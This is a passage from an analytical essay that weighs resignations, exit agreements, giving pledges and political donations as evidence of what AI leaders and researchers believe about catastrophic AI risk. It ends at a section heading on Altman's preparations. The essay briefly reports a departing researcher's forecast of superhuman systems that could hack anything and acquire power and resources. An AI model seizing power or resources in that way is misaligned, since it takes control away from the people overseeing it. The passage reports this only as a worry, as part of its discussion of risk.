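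If self-interest shapes founders' estimates of the risk, those estimates should fall as their stakes grow. Altman's may have fallen. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity, and in 2023 he said he did not think we would all go extinct. But the eight years of AI development in between could also have sincerely reassured him. Amodei's stated estimate has not fallen. It was 10% to 25% in 2023 and 25% in 2025, while the value of his shares grew many times over.

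But a founder can keep a high estimate of the risk and still reach a comfortable conclusion by overrating how much his own lab helps. That belief is more tempting to distort than the risk estimate, because it makes the danger a reason to continue and no test result or rival's mistake is likely to disprove it.

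## Leaving a lab: Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon

Founding a lab can bring money and influence, whereas leaving one usually means giving up both, so a departure should be better evidence that someone fears AI. The more the person gives up, the stronger the evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, gave up very little. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked most of his family's wealth. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, lost shares of unknown value. Hinton was a leader, but Kokotajlo and Coxon were staff, so those two departures are direct evidence only of their own beliefs, not of AI leaders' beliefs.

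### Hinton's retirement

Hinton helped invent the methods behind modern AI and later won a Nobel Prize. He resigned from Google at 75, after ten years there. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that he left specifically so that he could speak freely about the risk. Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away and no longer did. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton puts the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

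Hinton wrote on Twitter that the *Times* had wrongly implied that he left to criticise Google. He said he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI" without having to consider the effect on Google, and that the company "has acted very responsibly". He also told the BBC, "I'm 75, so it's time to retire."

Many people retire by Hinton's age whatever they think of AI. Suppose 30% of worried scientists in his position would leave in a given year, and 25% of unworried ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so his leaving raises a 20% prior that he was worried to only 23%. His departure also isn't evidence that Google was reckless, since he said it had acted responsibly.

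Hinton's actions after he left Google are more informative than his departure. He could have enjoyed his retirement and his reputation, but he spent much of his time warning people about the technology that had made him famous, and he told the *Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. The warnings brought him attention, though he already had plenty. They did not help him sell anything, and he no longer had an employer to protect. Leaving Google is weak evidence of what Hinton believes about AI risk, but it makes his later statements more credible than those of an executive who still has a company to run.

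### Kokotajlo and the exit agreement

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job included forecasting AI progress. In an earlier job he had predicted that AGI would arrive in about 2050. By June 2024 he thought there was a 50% chance of it by 2027, and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, according to a *New York Times* report republished by the NZ Herald. In 2023 he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". By Kokotajlo's account, Altman said he agreed, but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly".

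He then had to decide whether to sign a release. OpenAI paid its employees partly in units of equity that "vested", or became their own, over time. OpenAI's (2024) exit papers gave people who resigned 60 days to sign the release or lose even their vested units. Signing banned them from disparaging the company and required them to keep the terms of the release secret. If they broke it, OpenAI could take back the equity and recover its legal costs. Piper (2024), in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, reported that the ban on criticism was for life, and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it.

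Kokotajlo refused to sign. He valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, although Time puts it at about $2 million. Soon after leaving, he wrote that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. At $1.7 million, that means the family had about $2 million with the equity and would have had about $300,000 without it. If each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally, as economists often assume, someone with $100 million would have to lose $85 million to feel the same loss. By that measure, Musk made a far smaller sacrifice when he gave OpenAI $38 million.

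Kokotajlo probably did not lose his equity in the end. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that in May 2024, after Piper's story, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. According to Quartz, OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. But what his refusal reveals about his beliefs depends on what he expected to lose, and at the time he wrote about the equity as something he had given up.

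### The belief threshold for refusing

The threshold formula from the first section, p > (c − b) / (L × e), can be applied to his refusal with some made-up but not absurd numbers. Suppose Kokotajlo was sure he would lose the $1.7 million and expected no side benefit. Suppose he valued the loss from a catastrophe at $8 trillion, or $1,000 for each person alive, and thought his freedom to speak would avert a millionth of it. L × e is then $8 million, and the threshold is 1.7 / 8, or about 21%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

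| Changed assumption | Belief threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| He expected only a 50% chance of losing the equity | 11% |
| Speaking freely was worth $1 million to him for other reasons | 9% |
| His speech would avert a hundred-thousandth of the loss | 2% |
| His speech would avert a ten-millionth of the loss | Above 200%, so he would sign |
| He counted only his own household, at $30 million | Far above 100%, so he would sign |
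| Speaking freely was worth $1.7 million to him for other reasons | Zero |

The refusal is therefore compatible with almost any belief about AI risk. But someone who cared only about his own household would have signed even if he were certain of catastrophe, because one person's criticism would hardly change his family's chances. So Kokotajlo either cared a good deal about other people or wanted to speak for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

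At his stated risk of 70% and with no side benefit, refusing makes sense if L × e is more than about $2.4 million. That is a low threshold for an altruist who thinks public criticism can influence an AI company, so his refusal is consistent with the 70% he stated, but it would also have been consistent with 30%.

### Fear of catastrophe or freedom to speak

Kokotajlo could have signed the agreement, kept the $1.7 million, continued working on AI safety and spent the money on safety research. But he would have lost the right to criticise OpenAI, so his willingness to give up the money mostly shows how much he valued that right.

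The behaviour of his former colleagues supports this interpretation. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI released a majority of its past employees from these clauses, so signing must have been common. Some of those who signed were presumably worried about catastrophe too. If so, Kokotajlo differed from them mainly in how much he valued speaking freely, or in how well he could bear the loss.

People usually want to speak about a company when they think it is doing something important and wrong. Kokotajlo explained that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in the future, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He also said that media attention scared him a bit, which suggests he was not seeking fame. By June 2024 he was helping to organise an open letter in which current and former employees asked AI companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism and to let staff raise concerns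 about risk anonymously.

A few people with no fear of AI would also have refused, out of principle or anger at the company. Suppose 5% of worried employees would refuse at that price, compared with 1% of unworried ones. That ratio of 5 would raise a 20% prior probability that an employee was worried to about 56%. Both percentages are guesses, but unworried people seem very unlikely to give up most of their savings nearly as often as worried ones.

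### Coxon's unvested shares

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, aged 27. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he left with no Anthropic shares because they vest only after six months and he had been there for four. He still held equity in OpenAI.

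Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Nolan. Coxon says his first shares would have vested that month. Nobody can say how much he gave up without knowing the size of his grant, but he could have reduced the loss by waiting two months. Someone leaving for an ordinary reason would usually wait, so the timing is more informative than if he had left years before or after a vesting date.

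Leaving before he received a first batch of shares also made Coxon's warning more persuasive. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which he could not have said if he had owned the shares. The warning had the most force before the listing. Still, someone who believes a warning about AI is the most willing to give up money to make it persuasive.

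His forecast was vaguer than the reaction to it might suggest. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that he expected superhuman systems soon that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". His best-known claim was that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. That is a claim about other people's beliefs, and "could" covers a wide range of probabilities. The figure that became associated with the episode, more than 10% within a decade, came from Hubinger.

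### Other reasons to leave

Retirement explains much of Hinton's departure, but not Kokotajlo's or Coxon's. Burnout could explain almost any resignation from an AI lab, but it fits Kokotajlo poorly because a burnt-out person would have had good reason to sign OpenAI's papers, keep the $1.7 million and rest. It fits Coxon slightly better, since an exhausted person might not last another two months. However, he was well enough in November to address more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing.

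Conflict is harder to separate from fear as a reason for leaving. Kokotajlo had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders because of how they were handling the danger. Sutskever, who left a month later and went on to found Safe Superintelligence, had a more ordinary possible reason. He had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman had returned within days. Few people would stay long in that position, whatever they thought about AI.

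Resigning can also help someone start a new career. Coxon told Time that he was inspired by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, and that he hoped to do similar work. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign may also have helped his career, because some people in AI safety argued that anyone bound by such an agreement should not hold a leading position in the field. These side benefits lower the belief threshold. But a career spent warning about AI appeals mostly to people who think the warnings are true, and neither man needed to give up so much equity just to change jobs.

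Some of President Trump's aides saw Coxon's exit as a manoeuvre by effective altruists to bring about strict AI regulation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The aides were not neutral either. The administration opposed international controls on AI, and Trump's allies were campaigning to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", Curi and Caputo reported that month in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026).

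There is some evidence of planning. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's posts appeared, and that three AI policy accounts shared the posts within 15 minutes. Paddo considers this a normal press embargo. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) adds that Coxon was a fellow at a London "college of political technology" in 2021 and reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from a foundation close to the effective altruism movement in 2022, before he worked at either lab. Goertzel, an AI researcher who rejects the movement's view of AI, concludes that Coxon was a long-time doomer who chose when to go public.

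If Goertzel is right, Coxon's belief is more likely to be sincere, because he held it before he had anything to gain from a famous resignation. Goertzel himself says it "seems heartfelt". A sincere believer would also want his warning to reach as many people as possible, so a press plan is not evidence that Coxon is insincere. Goertzel's account does weaken the idea that Coxon became afraid because of something he saw inside the labs. If he was already afraid when he arrived, his fear is weaker evidence of what the labs know.

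### Who makes the news

News coverage of resignations is a poor guide to how many people are afraid, or how afraid they are. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, got about 6 million when he resigned in May 2024 with a similar warning. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team got about 1 million in February 2026. Coxon was the most junior of the three. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had since turned against data centres. He also cites research on "availability cascades", in which a claim becomes more believable simply because people keep hearing it.

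Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees who had signed the company's exit papers risked losing their equity if they criticised it. Someone who stayed silent might have left for a better job or been terrified of AI. Public statements therefore can't show which of the people who resigned before then were worried.

Departure rates would help, but there are few figures. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. This number comes from a critic of the company, and interpreting it depends on what share of OpenAI's other researchers left in the same period. If 10% did, something was driving out the safety staff in particular, but if 40% did, the failed attempt to remove Altman and job offers from rivals might explain most of the departures.

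There is better evidence that many concerned people stay. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Some of them may not have feared extinction. But they far outnumber the people who have resigned publicly, so looking only at resignations would miss most of the concern inside the labs.

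### Why a worried person might stay

Hubinger and Coxon appear to agree about the danger, yet one stayed and the other left. The difference in their jobs may explain it. A worried person deciding whether to leave has to compare how much good he can do outside the lab with how much he does inside. Call these e(out) and e(in). He will leave if

p × L × (e(out) − e(in)) + b > c.

Two hypothetical researchers both put the risk at 20% and value the loss at $8 trillion, which makes the expected loss $1.6 trillion. The first works on safety and thinks he averts a millionth of that loss inside the lab and would avert half as much outside. Leaving would cost him $0.8 million in expected protection, on top of his pay. The second makes models more capable and thinks his work adds a millionth to the expected loss. He expects to have no effect outside, so leaving is worth $1.6 million to him, and he will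 go if he gives up less than that. If both men doubled their estimate of the risk, the first would have more reason to stay and the second more reason to leave.

The departures fit this pattern fairly well. Coxon worked on capabilities and considered moving to safety research before he resigned, according to The Korea Daily's summary of the *Journal*. Robert O'Callahan, who left Google DeepMind the same month, said that his team aimed to make AI much cheaper and faster, and that he did not think this was good for people for now. Kokotajlo did work on risk, but he left after failing to persuade Altman to change course. That suggests he had come to think he could achieve less inside the company, and his estimate of the risk may not have risen.

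People worried about AI risk also join labs. Joe Carlsmith, who had led a team investigating AI risk at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

So staying is weak evidence of what someone believes about risk. Staying also pays better, and staff with valuable shares are as open to motivated reasoning as founders. People who stay for their influence should at least use it visibly. Hubinger did when he said publicly, shortly before the listing, that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence that was clearly on track. An employee who says he is there to improve safety but never objects to anything deserves less credit.

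### What the staff departures reveal about leaders

The only direct observation of a leader in Kokotajlo's story is that Altman agreed with him about safety and then did little. A leader might humour a worried employee like this because he thinks the danger is small, or because he thinks it is large but fears falling behind Google. The exit papers don't show what Altman believed either, since companies that sell nothing dangerous also try to silence former employees. Altman said he was embarrassed not to have known about the equity terms.

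Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). If he is right, they understate their concern in public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their warnings were marketing. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026). Marks added that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

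This evidence is second-hand, and Coxon and Marks are not fully independent witnesses, because Marks was responding to Coxon and worked at the same company. Coxon had spent only a few months there. He said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes, whereas staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" them, so his evidence of private fear is more convincing for Anthropic's leaders than for OpenAI's.

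The leaders' reactions add little evidence about their beliefs. Amodei said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but paddo points out that he gave up nothing by saying so. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that a week before the CNN interview, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing forward at all costs "absurd" once a person grasps the stakes. OpenAI had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

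The investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic really believed in the danger, the risk should appear in the prospectus for its share sale. The prospectus did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But investors may sue a company over a risk that its prospectus left out, so Anthropic would probably have included the warning even if its leaders had no fear of AI.

Coxon's and Marks's remarks are therefore the best evidence about leaders to come out of these departures. Suppose there is a 30% chance of hearing such accounts from staff if Anthropic's leaders are privately worried, and a 10% chance if they are not, because worried employees can misread their bosses or exaggerate. That 3-to-1 ratio would raise a 20% prior that the leaders are worried to about 43%. Coxon's lost shares matter here only because they make his account more credible.

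## Giving money away: the Anthropic founders' pledge

Kokotajlo risked about $1.7 million to be able to speak freely about AI. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away shares that were worth about $154 billion in early December 2026. But very little of that is known to have been given away so far, no law requires them to give the rest, and they gave inequality as their reason for the promise. Other people's much smaller gifts to AI safety are better evidence of what the donors believe about AI risk.

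### The promise and its size

Amodei announced the pledge in an essay in January 2026. All seven founders would donate 80% of their wealth, which Forbes then estimated at $3.7 billion each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). In October, in the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic described the commitment slightly more narrowly, as "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes" (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Anthropic also called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the timing, amounts and recipients are undecided (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

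The founders own almost equal stakes of about 240 million shares each. Together they held about 1.69 billion before the listing, roughly a tenth of the company, by the count of Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Investors in the last private funding round, in May and June, paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83. The price closed at $81.91 on 24 November, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), and stood at $114.44 on the morning of 4 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). Applying these prices to the 1.69 billion shares gives:

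| Price per share | All seven stakes | 80% pledged | Left for each founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90 (last private round) | $99 billion | $79 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $83 (offer price, 18 November) | $140 billion | $112 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $81.91 (close, 24 November) | $138 billion | $110 billion | $3.9 billion |
| $114.44 (morning of 4 December) | $193 billion | $154 billion | $5.5 billion |

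The pledge's value therefore rose by $44 billion in ten days, although no founder promised a larger share. The value the founders expected in January is better evidence of what they believed then. Based on the Forbes estimate, the seven pledged about $21 billion. At the valuation Anthropic was reportedly negotiating, the pledge would have been worth nearly twice that.

### What the money is for

Amodei's essay warned about several dangers of AI, but he connected the pledge to only one of them, "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He pointed out that Musk was already richer than John D. Rockefeller had been at his peak, before most of AI's effect on the economy had occurred. He also wrote that wealthy people have an obligation to help.

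A gift meant to reduce inequality reveals almost nothing about how likely the giver thinks extinction is. Suppose a founder values what a sum of money could do for other people at G, and what it could do for himself at K. If AI kills everyone before anyone spends the money, it is worthless whether he pledged it or kept it. With a risk belief of p, he will therefore pledge if

(1 − p) × G > (1 − p) × K,

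and (1 − p) cancels. A founder who puts the risk at 25% and one who puts it at 1% face the same choice. The cancellation is less exact for a catastrophe that leaves survivors, because money might still be useful to some of them.

The pledge is better evidence that the founders expect AI to become extremely powerful than that they fear it. Someone who thought the boom was a bubble would have little reason to worry that AI fortunes could break society. People who fear AI generally expect it to become extremely powerful, but so do its greatest enthusiasts.

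If the money went towards preventing a catastrophe, the founders' beliefs about risk would matter, because the benefit of giving would then include p × L × e. They have named no recipients, so they may still spend it that way. But a donor with that purpose would have some reason to hurry. If he thought the risk was spread evenly over the next ten years, money that arrived after five years could not reduce the first half of the risk.

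He would also have had a good reason to wait. A stake that Forbes valued at $3.7 billion in January was worth about $27.5 billion in early December, so a founder who kept his shares can now pay for about seven times as much research. But waiting risks leaving too little time to use the money, and a sincerely frightened person could choose either to give early or to wait.

### What a promise costs

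The pledge is revocable, so the founders give up no money until they transfer the shares. A founder who backed out would lose only some reputation, and one who kept the promise in full would still have $5.5 billion at the December price.

Losing 80% of a multibillion-dollar fortune is probably much less painful than losing the 85% that Kokotajlo risked, though the two would be close if each halving of a person's wealth hurt equally. A family in his position may have to give up a house or a secure retirement. Someone who falls from $27.5 billion to $5.5 billion gives up mostly influence and rank, and can recover some of both by deciding where the other $22 billion goes.

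Each founder also sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing, for about $280 million before fees and tax. This was only about 1.4% of their holdings, and selling some shares at a listing is a common precaution. But it means that a founder could give away every remaining share and still be very rich.

American tax law makes the gift cheaper than it looks. A Californian who sells shares that have risen from almost nothing can owe more than a third of the proceeds in tax. Giving the shares to charity generally avoids that tax, and the donor can deduct part of their value from other income. A founder who gives away $100 of shares therefore gives up less than $65 in spendable money.

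The pledge also has several side benefits. A promise to share the proceeds may soften public hostility to AI and help Anthropic recruit people who want their work to do good. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic wanted to claim a big mission in the prospectus while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it played down the danger of AI "quite a lot". A philanthropic pledge suits that aim because it conveys serious purpose without alarming investors. The founders can also keep their say in how the company is run after giving away nearly all their shares.

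Amodei may have made the founders' pledge out of generosity. Long before he co-founded Anthropic, he was an early signer of the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to charity. That history makes it more likely that he will keep the founders' pledge, and less likely that he made it out of fear of AI.

Rich people with no particular fear of AI also make promises of this size. In December 2015 Zuckerberg, who dismissed Musk's fears about AI, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, has also promised to give away most of his wealth. So the likelihood ratio for the Anthropic pledge can't be far above 1, and is probably about 1.2, the same as for Hinton's retirement. The seven founders' pledges should count as roughly one action, because they were announced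 together and each founder would have found it awkward to refuse.

### How often billionaires keep such promises

The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, offers the best record of what happens to promises like this one. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. The promise is moral and has no legal force. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, judged in its 2025 report *The Giving Pledge at 15* that 8 of the 22 American signers who had died had met the pledge.

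Eight out of 22 is 36%. If each Anthropic founder had the same chance of keeping the promise, we would expect two or three of the seven to do so. The base rate is uncertain, because 8 out of 22 is compatible with a long-run rate from about 20% to 57%. Outsiders also have trouble telling how much a dead billionaire gave, since estates take years to settle and some bequests are private.

The record for living signers looks worse. The institute found that only one couple among the original signers, Laura and John Arnold, had already given away enough to fulfill their pledge. The others still have time, but many have gained wealth faster than they have given it away. Someone who donates $1 billion a year while gaining $3 billion is generous but still falls further behind. The Anthropic founders could easily end up in this position if their shares keep rising.

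The founders' promise is in some ways harder to keep than the Giving Pledge. They pledged 80% rather than half, and most of them are young enough to put the decision off for decades. In their favour, their promise covers a specific block of shares, and Anthropic repeated it to investors. Their employees, many of whom are giving away shares themselves, will also notice whether they keep it. A fair guess might be somewhat above 36%, though nobody has a good way to work out how far above.

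Whether the founders keep their pledge matters more to charities than to anyone trying to work out what they believe about AI. Giving $22 billion to fight poverty would show that a founder meant what he said about inequality, but it would reveal almost nothing about how risky he thinks AI is.

### The shares that have already moved

At least one founder has already given some shares away. According to Lichtenberg, 4.6 million of the 245 million shares listed under Amodei's name, or just under 2%, are in donor-advised funds. Donors to these charitable accounts can't take their assets back, but they can advise on which charities should eventually receive them. Amodei still votes the shares but no longer owns them. They were worth about $526 million at the 4 December price.

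This gift is better evidence than the pledge because Amodei cannot take it back. The sum is large by ordinary standards, and he gave it before the listing, when he could not be sure what the shares would sell for. But a donor-advised fund has no deadline for making grants, and the money could go to AI safety, malaria treatment or a university. Until he recommends grants, the gift shows that he is willing to give money away, but it reveals little about which problem worries him most.

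If the founders give little more in the next few months, that will be weak evidence against their commitment to the pledge, because they agreed not to sell or transfer most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. This is a common condition of a share sale. According to Novaknown, about 29% of their shares become free roughly 180 days after the listing, in May 2027. They will be able to make large gifts from then on, so a lack of giving will be stronger evidence.

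Anthropic's scheme for its staff involves smaller pledges than the founders', but employees hand over their shares. They can pledge part of their equity to charity, and the company adds three shares for every one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every one pledged by newer employees. Canelakes cites estimates that about half the staff take part and have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would attract about $53 billion in matching shares at a share price of $95. Employees can't take back shares they have placed in donor-advised funds, although many can't transfer most of theirs until spring 2027.

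The roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity at the listing (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), so they have pledged about a tenth of what they own. This is a much smaller share than the founders' 80%, but the staff can't withdraw a gift once a fund has it, and most have far less left over than the founders do.

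The match makes each employee's gift weaker evidence of fear, even when it goes to AI safety, because a less worried employee would also find it worth giving. Suppose an employee gives up shares worth $1 million, gets no side benefit, and thinks that each $1 million spent on safety research would avert a loss he values at $2 million if the catastrophe came. Without a match, the gift is worth making only if he puts the risk above 50%. With a one-for-one match, $2 million goes to safety research and the threshold falls to 25%. With a three-for-one match, $4 million goes to research and the threshold falls to 12.5%.

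The match cost the leaders who set it up real money, because every share the company gives away makes the others worth slightly less. The founders own about a tenth of Anthropic, so they bear about a tenth of the $53 billion. The match would also have helped them recruit. When Anthropic was small, many of the people it wanted to hire were in or close to the effective altruism movement, and an offer to quadruple their donations would have appealed to them more than a higher salary.

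Anthropic has also made gifts as a company, which show something about its leaders' priorities, though the money isn't the founders' own. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to placing early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area, where the first recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. In 2026 it also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Only this last gift, about 9% of the total, has much to do with AI safety.

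The largest commitment is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, into which the company put 846.8 million shares, worth about $97 billion at the December price. Anthropic wholly owns the fund and has published no timetable for distributing the money. Its suggested uses include supporting nonprofits and paying groups of people directly, for example to soften AI's effects on workers. These uses make sense for a company that expects its product to put people out of work, and would make just as much sense if its leaders thought there was no chance of extinction.

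### Gifts aimed at AI safety

Musk's $10 million gift in January 2015 was far smaller than any of these sums, but its purpose was much clearer. It went to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity, which held a competition for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. That July the institute announced about $7 million in grants, funded mostly by Musk, to 37 research teams.

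Very few people would fund research on controlling AI unless they thought AI might need controlling, especially in 2015, when many scientists considered the subject eccentric. Someone who wants to look generous, save tax or ease a guilty conscience can give to a hospital instead. Musk also made his gift before he helped found OpenAI, so he had no lab whose reputation it could improve.

But $10 million was less than 0.1% of Musk's fortune, and the smaller the cost, the lower the risk needed to justify the gift. Suppose, as in the calculation for Kokotajlo, that he valued the loss from a catastrophe at $8 trillion. If he thought the research would avert a hundred-thousandth of that loss, then L × e is $80 million, and the gift was worthwhile only if he put the risk above 12.5%. If he thought it would avert a ten-thousandth, the threshold was 1.25%. Musk is confident in what money and engineers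 can do, so he may well have assumed a ten-thousandth or more.

The gift is therefore strong evidence that Musk did not consider the danger imaginary, and weaker evidence that he considered it likely. Suppose that in 2015, 5% of billionaires who put the risk above 10% would have made such a gift, and 1% of the rest would have, with most of the givers in that second group putting the risk at a few percent. The ratio is then 5, the same as for Kokotajlo's refusal to sign. The ratios match even though Musk would hardly have noticed the sacrifice, because his choice of cause provides most of the evidence that a painful sacrifice provides in other cases.

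A single gift also reveals less about the donor's current beliefs as time passes. Musk gave more to OpenAI in the following years, but his foundation now has about $16 billion, and *Fortune* reported that most of its 2025 giving went to another of his nonprofits. He may have lost interest in safety research or decided that xAI was a better way to make AI safe, so the lack of a second large gift is weak evidence of what he believes.

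Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given to AI safety repeatedly. He is an investor rather than a leader of a frontier lab, but he has closer ties to the labs than almost any other large donor. He invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. He also helped found the Future of Life Institute. For several years he publicly pledged to fund grants worth at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. For 2023 that minimum was $23.8 million, and he reported that his donations had funded $44 million in grants, mostly for work on threats to humanity, especially AI.

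Tallinn's commitment was as revocable as the Anthropic founders' pledge, but it came due every year. Outsiders could check each year whether he had paid, and he paid more than he had promised. Each payment also reflected what he believed at the time, so the payments are evidence that his fear lasted while AI investments were becoming very profitable.

Tallinn's investments make his beliefs harder to judge, because he helped fund labs that he may consider dangerous. He has said that he invests partly to have some influence over the companies, and has acknowledged that backing a safety-focused lab also adds another competitor. Even if he makes the grants to ease his conscience about the investments, that would imply he believes in the risk, because he would feel guilty about funding AI labs only if he thought they might do harm.

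A better objection is that a shareholder in Anthropic could fund AI safety for profit rather than out of fear, since some of the groups that safety donors support campaign for rules that could favour careful labs over careless ones. But this seems a roundabout way to make money, and much of Tallinn's giving has gone to technical and theoretical research with no obvious commercial value to him. If 10% of worried people with his wealth and contacts would give as he has, and 0.5% of unworried ones, the likelihood ratio is 20, which would raise a 20% prior that he is worried to 83%.

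The Anthropic founders could provide this kind of evidence with a small fraction of their pledge. One per cent would be about $1.5 billion, or 35 times what Tallinn's donations funded in 2023. If they spent that much on safety research outside Anthropic, where it could not improve the company's products, observers would learn more about their beliefs on AI risk than from the other 99% of the pledge.

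### Money against regulation

Some leaders have spent their own money in the opposite direction. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million to each of two political committees in the second half of 2025, according to US Federal Election Commission filings. One was MAGA Inc., the main committee supporting President Trump. The other was Leading the Future, which the Brockmans and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz set up with others to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. It opposes separate state AI laws and favours a single national framework. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

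The donation to MAGA Inc. is hard to interpret as evidence of beliefs about AI risk. Business leaders give to presidents to gain access or goodwill, or because they agree with them on other subjects. Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help elect Trump, while continuing to say that AI might destroy humanity.

Brockman's donation to Leading the Future is more specific evidence. If he thought the laws the group opposes would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, the donation puts an upper limit on how likely he thought one was. Suppose he expected weaker regulation to raise the value of his OpenAI stake by $500 million, for a gain of $475 million after his $25 million donation. If he also valued the loss from a catastrophe at $8 trillion and thought his donation would increase the expected loss by 0.1%, he would give only if he put the risk below about 6%. If he thought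 the increase would be 0.01%, the limit would be 59%, and at 0.001% there would be no limit.

He might also fear AI but think that fifty sets of state rules do nothing for safety, or that slowing American labs would let less careful Chinese ones take the lead. He would then see the donation as harmless or even protective. Brockman co-founded OpenAI partly on the argument that the right people should develop advanced AI first, and opposing rules that might slow the company is consistent with that.

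Even so, unworried executives seem more likely to pay for such a campaign than worried ones, because worried executives would at least hesitate to attack the author of a safety law. If 5% of unworried executives and 2% of worried ones with a similar stake would do it, the likelihood ratio is 0.4, and a 20% prior probability that an executive is worried falls to about 9%. The drop would be larger without the financial motive.

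Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action supports the other side of the same fight, but that money came from the company, whereas the Brockmans gave their own. Anthropic's founders own about a tenth of the company, so their combined share of the gift was about $4 million, or less than $600,000 each. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to give, since safety rules would probably burden it less than they would some of its competitors.

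## Preparing for disaster: Altman, Zuckerberg and Sutskever

Few people would pay for AI safety research unless they cared about others, but even a selfish leader who feared a disaster would have a reason to buy supplies and shelters, which protect him and his family. He would also not need to tell anyone about them. Such purchases should therefore be good evidence of what he believes. But most of the preparations AI leaders have made or talked about would help in a pandemic or a nuclear war and would be useless against a superhuman AI that had taken control.

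### Altman's supplies and land

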